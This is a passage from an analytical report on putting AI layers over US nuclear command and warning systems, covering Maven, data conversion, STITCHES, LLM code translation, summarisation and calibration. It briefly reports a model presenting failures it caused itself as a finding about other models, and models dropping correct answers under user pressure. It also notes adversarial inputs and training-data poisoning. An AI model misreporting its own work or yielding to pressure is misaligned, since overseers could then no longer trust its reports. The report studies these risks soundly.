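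The Minuteman III agent would have an easier task than an AI layer over NC3. It would draw on about 60 sources, most of them presumably under one programme, compared with 250 for NC3, and its users could take a day to check a doubtful answer. Success would be modest evidence that an NC3 layer could work. If the agent fails, as the earlier attempts did, it will be hard to argue that the same approach would succeed with more owners, more secrecy and less time.

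### Maven: one screen over many sources

The Pentagon already uses a shared AI platform to combine data from many sources for conventional war. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to automate finding objects in drone video. It led to the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that shows data from many sensors on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024.

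Before Project Maven, analysts worked with several disconnected systems, and sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places, because many sensors had their own data formats. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven now uses image-recognition models to mark possible targets and language models to answer questions and look for patterns. It can also rank the aircraft or missiles available for a strike on the same screen.

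Maven has replaced several of the tools that people used to read the data. In May 2026, Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens" before Maven (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). By September, he was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). One example is the Command Post Computing Environment, whose tasks Maven is meant to automate (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

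Maven replaced at most ten screens, while its 179 data sources remained, with the same owners and faults. An AI layer over NC3 would probably also leave the underlying systems in place. It could spare officers from comparing displays by hand, but the armed services would still have to maintain every radar, satellite and link, as well as the connections to the new layer.

Even so, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. If Cukor's estimate is roughly right, much of the improvement may have come from putting the data in one place, which does not always require AI. This is encouraging for NC3, because a shared display without machine learning would be easier to test.

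Public reports of Maven's progress differ. Stanley told Congress that it had more than 50,000 users. CSIS estimated about 80,000, assuming that the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claims it had been. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command uses it. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cites sources who said that the Pentagon had disclosed little progress beyond "fragmented deployments". Both reports could be true, since a command can have accounts on Maven without relying on it for much.

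In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a formal acquisition programme by the end of September. The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to give more people access to it. In August the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it was still evaluating its options.

Maven has also shown how quickly an AI component can become unavailable. Its language-model features ran on Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on military use of the model, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. Because parts of NC3 stay in service for forty years, an AI layer would have to keep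 working through many changes of model, and each new model could interpret the same reports differently.

Maven is a conventional system outside NC3, but it could influence a nuclear decision in the indirect way that Cotton wanted researchers to study. STRATCOM is a combatant command, so if Bloomberg's report covers all of them, STRATCOM uses Maven too, though it is not publicly known what for. Stanley told Congress that Maven provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president. Both would also be on the emergency conference line after a missile warning.

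Leaders would find a missile warning far more convincing if an attack already seemed likely. They judge that likelihood from the general course of a crisis, which they may be following on Maven. If Maven wrongly showed an enemy preparing to escalate, they would be more likely to believe a false missile warning, even if no AI had helped produce it.

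## How can data from old and new systems be put into a common form?

Before an officer or an AI layer can interpret reports from many systems, software has to make the reports comparable. It copies the data from each source, decodes them, converts clocks and units, works out which reports concern the same object, and records where each piece of data came from. An error in any of these steps looks like ordinary data to the officer or AI.

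### One missile, two reports

In this invented example, a new infrared satellite tracks a missile until its engine stops at 12:04:00. Eight minutes later, an old radar picks up the same missile.

| | Old radar | New satellite | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 40 characters in fixed positions | Labelled fields | Labelled fields |
| Time | 43916 seconds since midnight, from a clock that is four seconds slow | 12:04:00 universal time | Universal time |
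| Position | Range of 1600 nautical miles, with bearing and elevation | Latitude, longitude and height in metres | Latitude, longitude and height in kilometres |
| Signal quality | Blank | 0.97 | A number from 0 to 1, or "not reported" |

The software first has to copy the radar's report without disturbing the radar. Requesting new data every second might keep an old radar computer so busy that it sends its own warning late. Tapping the line on which the radar already sends its reports is safer. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, has a similar worry about AI agents on military networks. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes him as saying he cannot accept the risk that an agent's configuration change cuts off troops in combat.

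Decoding means working out what each character stands for. This radar leaves the quality field blank when it has not measured the signal. A decoder that turned the blank into a zero would make a good detection look worthless. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a similar mistake in real software. A table-reading program could tell a missing value from empty text, but a language model's translation of it could not.

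The next step is to match the systems' clocks and units. If the software reads 1,600 nautical miles as kilometres, it places the missile 1,363 kilometres too close to the radar, but someone would probably notice an error that large. A clock that is four seconds slow is more dangerous, because the missile travels about seven kilometres a second and a position that is off by 28 kilometres still looks plausible.

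To decide whether both reports concern one missile, the software predicts where the missile seen by the satellite should be when the radar detects something, and compares the two positions. Suppose it accepts a match within 20 kilometres. With the clock uncorrected, the positions are 28 kilometres apart, so it counts two missiles. A limit of 50 kilometres would avoid that error but might merge two real missiles flying 40 kilometres apart. When there are many objects, programs usually discard unlikely pairs first to save time. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation, notes that a language model used later cannot recover a correct pair discarded at this step.

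Finally, the software should keep a provenance record of the radar's original 40 characters, the time they arrived and every conversion it applied. If engineers discover a week later that the radar's clock was slow, they can use the record to find which tracks were affected and recalculate them.

### A common standard or many translators

A common standard simplifies translation because each system needs only two converters, one to the standard format and one from it, however many other systems it exchanges data with.

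It is hard to get everyone to agree on a standard and then keep to it. Fortunato (2016), in *STITCHES*, a set of slides on a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, objects that a standard meant to suit everyone takes enormous effort to change and is not ideal for any particular use. Jones (2019), in *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain*, adds that military systems drift from the standard as they change to meet new threats. Even two versions of the same standard often need hand-written code to connect them. Both were promoting an alternative, but the Air Force's trouble with communications protocols at Cheyenne Mountain supports their objections.

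Hand-written translators suit a small number of important links. An engineer who knows both systems can preserve every field, and a reviewer can read the result. But a later change to one radar's format may break every translator attached to it.

### STITCHES

DARPA's STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems) generates translators automatically. Engineers describe each system's messages and their fields as points in a network, then write conversions that link one point to another. To connect two systems, a program searches for a path between their formats and combines the conversions along it into one translator.

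Fortunato gives an example with three clocks. A tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17, and a display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. Nobody has written a conversion from the tracker to the display, but the program finds a path through the sensor. Given a tracker time of 100, it adds 17 to get the sensor's time, 117, and then subtracts 36 to get the display's time, 81.

A new system therefore needs links to only one or a few systems already in the network. Fortunato estimates that adding a system takes days, which is done once for each version, and that connecting systems in a new combination takes hours. If an old system must not be altered, it can keep its protocol while the translator runs on a separate computer.

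In his speed tests, the translators handled about 700 to 3,000 megabits a second, depending on how many fields they had to change, with delays of at most about two milliseconds. The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 request for missile-tracking software specifies bursts of roughly 670 megabits a second, so even the slowest rate would be just fast enough. But the tests ran on a single workstation, with no network and the security checks switched off.

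A path loses information if any format along it lacks a field for that information. In one of Fortunato's examples, an upgraded radar can feed older trackers only by dropping its more detailed signal. A mistake in one link also affects every path that uses it. If an engineer typed 16 instead of 17 for the tracker's clock, every connection through that link would be wrong by the same amount. A single link could become a common-cause failure, and the systems on either side of it would agree on the wrong time.

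STITCHES can also check each message against a list of permitted properties and suppress any that fail. This protects against forged or corrupted data, but in a warning system it could discard a true report of something unusual, so messages that fail should go to a person instead.

C4ISRNET's *Is the Google Translate of sensor systems coming?* (2018) describes a flight test of STITCHES by DARPA and Lockheed Martin, in which a ground station, a flying test bed and two other aircraft exchanged data, with other systems simulated. DARPA (2020) said that in a later Air Force demonstration, STITCHES carried the machine-to-machine messages for fire control against cruise missiles, without hardware upgrades or a common standard. These trials show that STITCHES can connect working equipment quickly. They are weaker evidence that it converts data accurately, because a wrong conversion can run as smoothly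 as a correct one, and the flight test involved few systems.

The project also had trouble finding a permanent owner. FedScoop's *DARPA program that could enable JADC2 at risk of slipping* warned that it might not make the move from research to the offices that buy and maintain equipment. Defense Daily reports that it did become an Air Force programme, and according to AFCEA's *Wing Advances Key Machine-to-Machine Communications Tool*, the service's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing took on its development. In NC3, someone would have to maintain the network of conversions for as long as the systems it connects are in use, which can be forty years.

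Preston Dunlap, then the Air Force's chief architect, told reporters that STITCHES was like Google Translate, except that it needed to make each translation only once. A language model could translate every message as it arrives, or it could help engineers write a converter once, which they then test and freeze. The frozen converter is much better for warning data because it always gives the same output for the same input.

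### Language models that match fields

Before engineers can convert data between systems, someone has to identify which differently named fields mean the same thing. This is called schema matching, and language models are good at the simple cases. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 to match the columns of nine public tables about video games, companies and music releases to standard layouts. It got all 67 matches right, as graduate students had. Two of the tables had only labels such as "Attribute_1", so the model had to infer each column's meaning from its values.

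The tables were small and public, and each column matched exactly one other. GPT-5.2 may also have seen them in training, whereas it is unlikely to have seen a classified radar format. In the next step, the conversion code accepted an album length of 2,000 minutes, though the figure was probably in seconds. *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in real projects people still have to check the proposed matches.

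Matching individual records is harder, and more like deciding whether two sensors detected the same object. In *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (2026), Monka, Anantharam and colleagues matched vehicle records from different catalogues at Bosch. One catalogue might give an engine's size as 1000 cubic centimetres and another as 1.0 litre. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a program misses true matches or makes false ones.

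On one make of car, a small GPT-5.4 model scored 0.21 on its own and 0.63 when ordinary code first removed candidates that broke hard rules, such as those with a different engine code. The average over seven makes was 0.70. Using a bigger model did not make up for the lack of this filter. In an artificial test full of misleading near-matches, only about 10 per cent of the unaided choices made by either the largest or the smallest of three models obeyed the rules.

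The models were also unreliable at writing the rules. They usually identified the right fields, but for one make they left out the conversion to litres, and for another they invented a substitution that ruined an exact engine code. An engineer who checked only the field pairings would have missed both errors.

Bosch's method suits warning data because physics sets strict limits on which matches are possible. Software can reject any match that would require a missile to fly impossibly fast, and a model, if needed, can choose among the rest. But these rules are reliable only if the clocks and units are correct. In the invented example, applying the 20-kilometre rule to times from the slow clock would exclude the correct match.

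### Language models that translate old code

When documentation is missing, the old program may be the only complete description of a format. A language model can explain the program or rewrite it in a modern language. It can also extract field definitions from a scanned manual, but a manual describes what the designers intended, which may differ from what the program does. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes legacy behaviour that violates the product's original definition but has become part of the product over time. A rewrite that followed the manual would correct such behaviour and could break anything that depends on it.

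Recent studies find that models translate much of a program correctly but seldom all of it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code move 12 features of a shopping-mall management system, more than twenty years old, from Visual Basic 6 to C#. They then compared the rules and stored data of the two versions. With one attempt per feature and no human correction, the new version was 92 per cent equivalent to the old for simple features and 47 per cent for complex ones, averaging 70 per cent overall.

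Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *SWE Refactor Bench*. Eight leading models made 520 attempts to move 20 whole programs to a new language, framework, platform or build system. Each result had to pass thousands of fixed checks, and then six AI agents searched for remaining differences. Only 28 attempts passed everything, including 4 of the 182 that changed the programming language. Many attempts narrowly failed the fixed checks. Of the 340 that actually replaced the old technology, 58 per cent passed at least 99 per cent of these checks, but only 26 per cent passed them all.

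One of the small differences was that the original program accepted a comma before the fraction of a second in a timestamp, while the translated one treated the same timestamp as plain text. In a warning system, this could leave a converted radar report with no usable time. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, had 5 of its 20 attempts accepted at its best setting, and newer models would probably do better.

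Languages with little public code are harder for models to translate. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used older and smaller models to translate 319 short programs into C from COBOL, a business language designed in 1959. The models' initial translations passed 29 to 39 per cent of the test cases, and automatic repair raised this to between 58 and 72 per cent. No translated program passed every test. Old military software may be harder still, since public models have presumably been trained on even less of it.

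Checking the translations is as difficult as making them. Hassnain retested the published output of eleven tools that use language models to translate C into Rust, and found 160 defects, with some in every tool's output. One function should have combined four bytes into the number 775,475,992 but instead added them to get 337. The tools' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of these, the checks had never compared the C and Rust versions on an input that would reveal the fault. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes a public test set, built by MIT Lincoln Laboratory for a DARPA programme, that should make such tools easier to compare.

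Translated code may behave differently from the original even after a mathematical proof that the two are equivalent. Blain (2026), in *IRONPROOF*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 alone failed on 54 of 94 COBOL programs, counting translations that his software could not verify. Blain is developing a competing tool, which translates by fixed rules and then tries to prove that the old and new programs are equivalent. But when he checked 49 of the "proved" programs against a real COBOL system, the results differed for 24. The proofs compare mathematical descriptions of the programs that leave out rounding and overflow. For an old radar, translations should therefore be checked against the working equipment and its recorded output.

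Thorough testing against the original program helps. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation of a 33,429-line COBOL program into Java at American Express. The researchers generated 849 test cases, found 61 defects and corrected the translation software until the outputs they compared agreed in every case. The tests did not cover 833 of the program's 3,806 branches (alternative routes through the code).

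### What a tolerable error rate would mean here

A company that links 99 per cent of its records correctly can fix the rest when customers complain. At the same rate, software handling the 400,000 observations a day that once overloaded SPADOC would link 4,000 of them incorrectly each day. Later observations of the same objects would expose many of these errors, but a missile warning leaves little time to wait for more data.

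Errors made when matching fields are more serious because they repeat. Suppose 250 systems supply 20 fields each and a model correctly matches 99.5 per cent of these 5,000 fields. The remaining 25 would be wrong in every message until someone noticed.

An average error rate can also hide failures on the rare inputs that matter most. In Hassnain's study, 121 of the 160 defects appeared only on inputs that the tools' own checks had never included. A company might accept some faults on unusual inputs because they are a small share of its transactions, but in nuclear warning a real attack would be an unusual input. A converter could handle decades of test launches correctly and then fail because a large raid needed four digits in a field that had only held three. Engineers would therefore have to test the limits of every field and correct every error they found.

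### Secrecy, slow links and old computers

The parts of NC3 hold information at different levels of secrecy, and a combined picture needs at least as much protection as its most secret part. To share it more widely, officials have to remove or blur details. If they rounded the satellite's position data to hide how accurate the satellite is, the 20-kilometre matching rule might stop working. Secrecy also limits the choice of AI. *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping* notes that the most advanced models are typically available only through outside services. The Pentagon could not send classified formats to those services, so it would need models on its own classified networks.

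Engineers can connect networks through devices that physically allow data to move in only one direction. If data can move only from a radar to the combined database, someone who breaks into the database cannot use the link to reach the radar. But the receiver cannot request lost messages, so the sender has to repeat messages and number them so that the receiver can detect gaps.

Some of the links most likely to survive a nuclear attack are slow. On a line that carries 300 bytes a second, a 300-byte report takes one second to send, or four seconds with 900 bytes of provenance attached. The sender could instead attach a short reference number and keep the full provenance record at the sensor site, but commanders would lose that record if an attack destroyed the site.

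Old computers built to withstand radiation may have no spare capacity for new software. A separate computer can convert the data, as STITCHES allows, but it would have to withstand the same attack as the computer it serves. If documentation for a data format is missing, engineers can work out the format by recording what the system sends during known events, such as test launches. These recordings would not show what the system sends in a large attack.

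### Pooled data and the Cloud One breach

Putting data in one place makes them easier to use but also increases what an intruder can gain. Someone who broke into a combined store, rather than one radar's records, might learn what every sensor saw at a given moment, and so what they all missed. Altering the data would be worse than stealing them, because one false entry could reach everyone who relied on the common picture.

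Scattered data are not automatically safer, however. Sixty separate stores must each be defended, and Stanton said the military had deferred maintenance of its networks for three decades. Suppose each of the 60 stores has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a year. On average, intruders would get into 1.2 stores a year. If a single, better-defended store held all the data and had a 1 per cent chance of a breach, the average loss would fall to 0.6 stores' worth of data a year, but any breach would expose everything at once. A business might reasonably prefer the lower average, but the simultaneous loss should count for more with the designers of NC3, who duplicated its parts so that no single loss would disable it.

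The 2026 breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared computing platform, illustrates only part of the risk of pooling. The platform combines applications for command and control, logistics, personnel and other work. *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (DefenseScoop, 2026) cites a Reuters report that intruders entered earlier in the year and that the Air Force discovered this only during an upgrade. They reached the "control plane", from which administrators manage the platform. One expert told DefenseScoop that this made the applications inside much easier to reach.

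But according to the Associated Press, the intruders did not compromise any classified or mission-critical systems, and it is still unclear what information they saw. The breach also does not show that separate systems would have been safer. It is a fair example of how shared controls widen a breach and how late an owner may notice one, but it is not evidence that intruders could reach pooled nuclear data on a classified network.

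Designers could limit the harm by copying only the fields that the AI layer needs, encrypting each source's data with a different key, and deleting old data. Deletion conflicts with keeping original messages for later checks, so each sensor's owner might have to keep the originals.

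## How well can AI draw conclusions from conflicting and incomplete reports?

Even if the conversion works and every report reaches the AI layer with the right time, units and source, the software still has to interpret the reports. This can involve three jobs: classifying single signals, such as deciding whether a flash of heat came from a missile; monitoring many streams of data for anything unusual; and writing the summary that a commander reads. A program can be excellent at one of these jobs and poor at another.

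Researchers have tested language models on hospital records, web pages and other ordinary documents. Error rates for missile-warning classifiers are harder to find, presumably because an enemy could use them to learn what the sensors miss. Even for written intelligence, *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), which introduces a test of 5,525 questions about 415 strategic and intelligence reports, says it is unclear how reliably current models can answer such questions. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from other fields, and some of it will not apply to nuclear command systems.

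### Classifying sensor signals

An infrared classifier uses measurements such as an object's brightness and speed to score each possible cause of a signal, from a missile to sunlight on a cloud. Agahi describes software of this kind that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile, so that operators can rule out false tracks. Agahi gives no error rates for it.

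Older warning software interprets conflicting and incomplete reports using rules that people wrote. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that such software often improves reliability in predictable settings but does poorly in new ones, because it can only follow the rules it has. Machine learning has a similar weakness. Mishra and Reiner note that AI designed for one narrow task often needs retraining when its surroundings change.

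Machine learning is still probably best suited to classification, because the question is narrow and engineers can check many of the answers against launches whose time and place they know. But even a correct classification doesn't establish a launch's purpose, which, as Agahi points out, depends on a political and military context that the software may lack.

### Training without an attack

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test their models on data from test flights, space launches, exercises and simulations. Data from a real attack could differ from the data the models were trained on, a problem called distribution shift.

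A high test score can hide poor performance on rare events. In a hypothetical example, a classifier is right 99.9 per cent of the time on ordinary events but only 50 per cent of the time on large raids, which make up 1 per cent of the test cases. Its overall accuracy is still 99.4 per cent. If the developers leave large raids out of the test because they have no recordings of any, the score rises to 99.9 per cent, although the classifier is no better.

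If every attack in a model's training data is simulated and every harmless example is a real recording, the model could score perfectly by learning to recognise the simulator. Simulated data usually differ slightly from real data, perhaps because the background noise is too regular. In service, the model might dismiss a real attack because the noise would be real. It might also be certain that a simulation was an attack if one leaked into the live system, as happened in November 1979. Developers can reduce the risk by simulating harmless events too, or by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings, but they cannot easily show that they have removed every such clue.

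Ordinary software can also fail in conditions its testers did not anticipate. Horowitz and colleagues describe a software fault in 2007 that caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. An engineer who finds a fault like that can correct the line of code. The usual remedy for a neural network is to add training examples and retrain it, which may change its answers to other inputs.

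A simulated missile can be close to a real one. A missile's heat depends on its fuel, engine, speed and altitude, so engineers can calculate what a satellite should see and compare the result with real launches. These include the Air Force's Minuteman III tests and the rockets that carry satellites into orbit several times a week. Satellites could also observe real salvos during Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024, though the missiles were shorter-range. Many features of a large raid follow from those of single missiles, so simulations can reproduce them too.

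But physics does not determine what an enemy would choose to do. Engineers cannot use it to work out in what order the missiles would launch, which links the enemy would jam first or which sensors would still be working. The problem is worse for a language model that has to summarise an attack, because its input would include voice reports, intelligence notes and messages from people under great stress, none of which can be derived from physics. Exercise writers make these up, so a model trained on exercises learns what those writers imagined.

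### Finding anomalies in many streams

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alert when new data differ by more than some threshold. It can be trained without examples of an attack, but an alert means only that something is unusual. A failing power supply, a new type of space rocket and a first strike would all trigger one.

Rare mistakes add up when a detector monitors many data streams. If 250 systems each send one reading a minute, the detector checks 360,000 readings a day. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce 36 false alerts a day. Reducing that to one a month would require a rate of about one in eleven million, and a detector set that strictly would probably miss small faults.

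If three radars that share a power supply all become noisy at once, software that compares their data and has a record of the shared supply can issue one alert instead of three and identify the likely cause. An officer who sees only one radar's data could not do this. This depends on an accurate record of what the systems share, which NC3's owners would have to compile and keep up to date.

What counts as normal also changes. A more sensitive infrared satellite will record faint events that its predecessor missed, and a detector trained on the old satellite's data may treat them all as anomalies. Engineers can retrain it on recent data, but if those data contain a fault that is slowly getting worse, the detector will learn to treat the fault as normal. The hardest case would be war, when jamming, damaged links and emergency procedures could make nearly every stream unusual. The detector might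 then send alerts about all of them just when the crew needed to know which ones mattered.

After an alert, someone has to decide whether a real event or an equipment fault caused it. Leading models can get this kind of judgement wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Although it had set the limit itself, it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI layer that made the same mistake would report a fault in the warning system as a real event. This was a single case in an office task, so it cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

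### Contradictory sources

Language models are good at finding contradictions when asked a narrow question. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, collected 2,293 cases in which a model had to decide whether a set of documents both supported and contradicted a claim. The model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, compared the claim with each document separately, and a simple rule combined the answers. This method was right in 93 per cent of cases. It found 90 per cent of the real conflicts, and 98 per cent of the conflicts it reported were real.

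It did worst on ambiguous questions, missing about 16 per cent of the conflicts. One such question was about the population of a town, for which the documents gave figures from different dates. Warning data present the same difficulty, because a satellite's count at 12:04 and a radar's count at 12:12 can differ and both be correct.

Models do much worse when they have to write a report. Liu and colleagues gave three models the conflicting documents on 100 contested subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One set of instructions did not mention disagreement, a second told the model to hedge, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting conflicts. The table gives the average share of claims in a report that some documents supported and others contradicted. Lower is better, because a sentence that acknowledges both sides does not count as contradicted.

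| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

The instructions made almost no difference. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a report that attributes one view to one source and the opposite view to another can still count as two contradicted claims. The models were also fairly small, and Liu and colleagues call the result suggestive. Still, anyone who hopes to fix an AI layer by telling it to mention disagreements should test whether that works.

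Looking for conflicts between reports before writing a summary seems safer. Liu and colleagues found that giving a model all the documents at once was faster but often less accurate, because models merged or overlooked contradictory details. Comparing each claim with each source separately avoids this, but checking a summary of 20 claims against 250 sources would take 5,000 comparisons. Computers can run these in parallel if the command post has enough computing power.

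Telling a model that its sources disagree also improves its answers. In another experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reconsidered 221 answers after being told of the disagreement. It corrected 74 per cent of the 50 wrong answers and changed 3 per cent of the 171 right ones to wrong answers. Three other models corrected between 37 and 64 per cent of their wrong answers.

One of the spoiled answers was to the question of whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, where the law bans only importing and selling it. The model first answered correctly, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing was illegal too. In early warning, five reports that all repeat one satellite's detection could sway a model in the same way, unless it also takes into account where the reports came from.

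### What a summary leaves out

An omission is harder for an officer to check than an invented statement, because there is no statement to trace to a source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can be supported throughout and still lack a condition or quantity that the reader needs. For example, "Two satellites report a launch" could be accurate but leave out that a working radar, which should have seen the missile by then, has detected nothing.

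Medicine provides the best measurements, because hospitals already use language models to summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five fabrications. An earlier evaluation of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries found omissions in 47 per cent and fabrications in 42 per cent. The two reviews may have counted errors differently, but they suggest that fabrications have become rarer while omissions remain common.

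Lin and colleagues then built a program to look for omissions. They trained it on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would have covered in the summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers them. The researchers tested it on summaries of 25 hospital stays written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions per summary. They confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful, counting any omission that at least one of them confirmed. The real number could be higher, since they reviewed only the program's top suggestions, or lower if both clinicians had to agree.

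That method depends on thousands of good human summaries of the same kind of event. NORAD's officers have assessed many thousands of sensor reports, and a program might learn from their records what matters in a routine launch or a false alarm. The records would contain no summary of an actual attack, in which different facts might matter.

Karkehabadi and colleagues instead alter one fact in the source and measure how strongly the summary depends on it. In 80 matched pairs of summaries, their best method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that looked only at the text scored 0.64. Someone has to choose the fact in advance, so the approach suits facts already known to be essential, such as whether a second sensor has confirmed a launch. A warning centre could protect those facts more simply by having ordinary software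 display each one in a compulsory field on the screen.

Adding sources may make omissions worse. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) tested models on writing reports about public opinion, and the reports' titles and summaries were best when the models had 10 to 20 news articles to work from. Newer models may handle more, but the result is a reason to doubt that a summary of 250 systems would be better than a summary of the 20 that matter.

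Choosing those 20 requires judging what is important, which current models still find difficult. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are among the strongest available, so strong models have this difficulty too. However, Epoch's research is open-ended, while a warning officer's list of important facts is shorter and better known.

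### Stated confidence

A warning officer needs to know how likely a conclusion is to be right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it answers with 80 per cent confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been in a particular place at a particular time.

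The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and stated 25 per cent confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several of the others.

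The best models can therefore state their confidence about as well as a person, at least on short questions. It is less clear whether they could do so in unfamiliar conditions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a stated confidence is just generated text, and that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. It also cites evidence that models judge themselves less accurately when the data differ from what they were trained on. In an earlier case of misplaced machine confidence, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles in 1983 with the "highest" confidence, according to Horowitz and colleagues.

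A model's confidence may be more useful for ranking its answers than as a literal probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give each a probability. After an audit, 87 remained for it to attempt. When a problem it solved was paired with one it did not, the solved problem had the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time (a ranking score of 0.714). Similar confidence ratings could help a crew decide which reports to examine first, but they would be a weak reason to ignore those ranked lowest.

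Forecasting is closer to a warning officer's job, because the evidence is incomplete and nobody yet knows the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.161 for the best language model it examined and 0.084 for the community of human forecasters (lower scores are better). That comparison dates from May 2026, and newer models may have closed some of the gap.

Even an excellent Brier score would mean little for nuclear warning, because a program that always put the chance of an attack at zero would have had a perfect score every day so far. Testers would have to look separately at how a program handled simulated attacks, which raises the problem of missing data again.

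### Deception and corrupted data

An enemy who knew that AI was interpreting the sensor data might try to mislead it. Horowitz and colleagues described two general methods in 2019. An attacker can craft false data that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. They wrote that training against the first method helped somewhat but that there was no known solution at the time.

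An attacker would presumably try to hide an attack, since a false alarm might provoke the strike it feared. A third country that wanted two others to fight could try to fake one. Accidental data corruption can also hide a real attack or create the appearance of a false one, so many of the same protections apply. The most useful is still dual phenomenology, because a deceiver would have to produce false infrared and radar data that agreed about the position, speed and timing of every object. Ordinary software can check whether the two sets of data agree.

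Written reports are easier to falsify because physics puts fewer limits on what they can contain. Models may also yield to pressure from their own users. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) describes a test of 14 leading models on artificial data with a known right answer. The models most likely to reach that answer under neutral conditions were often the most likely to abandon it when pushed towards a different one. An officer who asks "How many missiles are coming?" may unintentionally push a model in this way. If the Pentagon chose a model only by its accuracy on neutral questions, it might choose one that an anxious crew could easily sway.

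### Several models as checks on each other

One precaution is to ask several models and accept the majority answer. As with sensors, this works well if their errors are independent. But copies of the same model share all their training, so running three copies mainly catches random variation in the answers. An error that comes from the training will usually appear in all three.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies.

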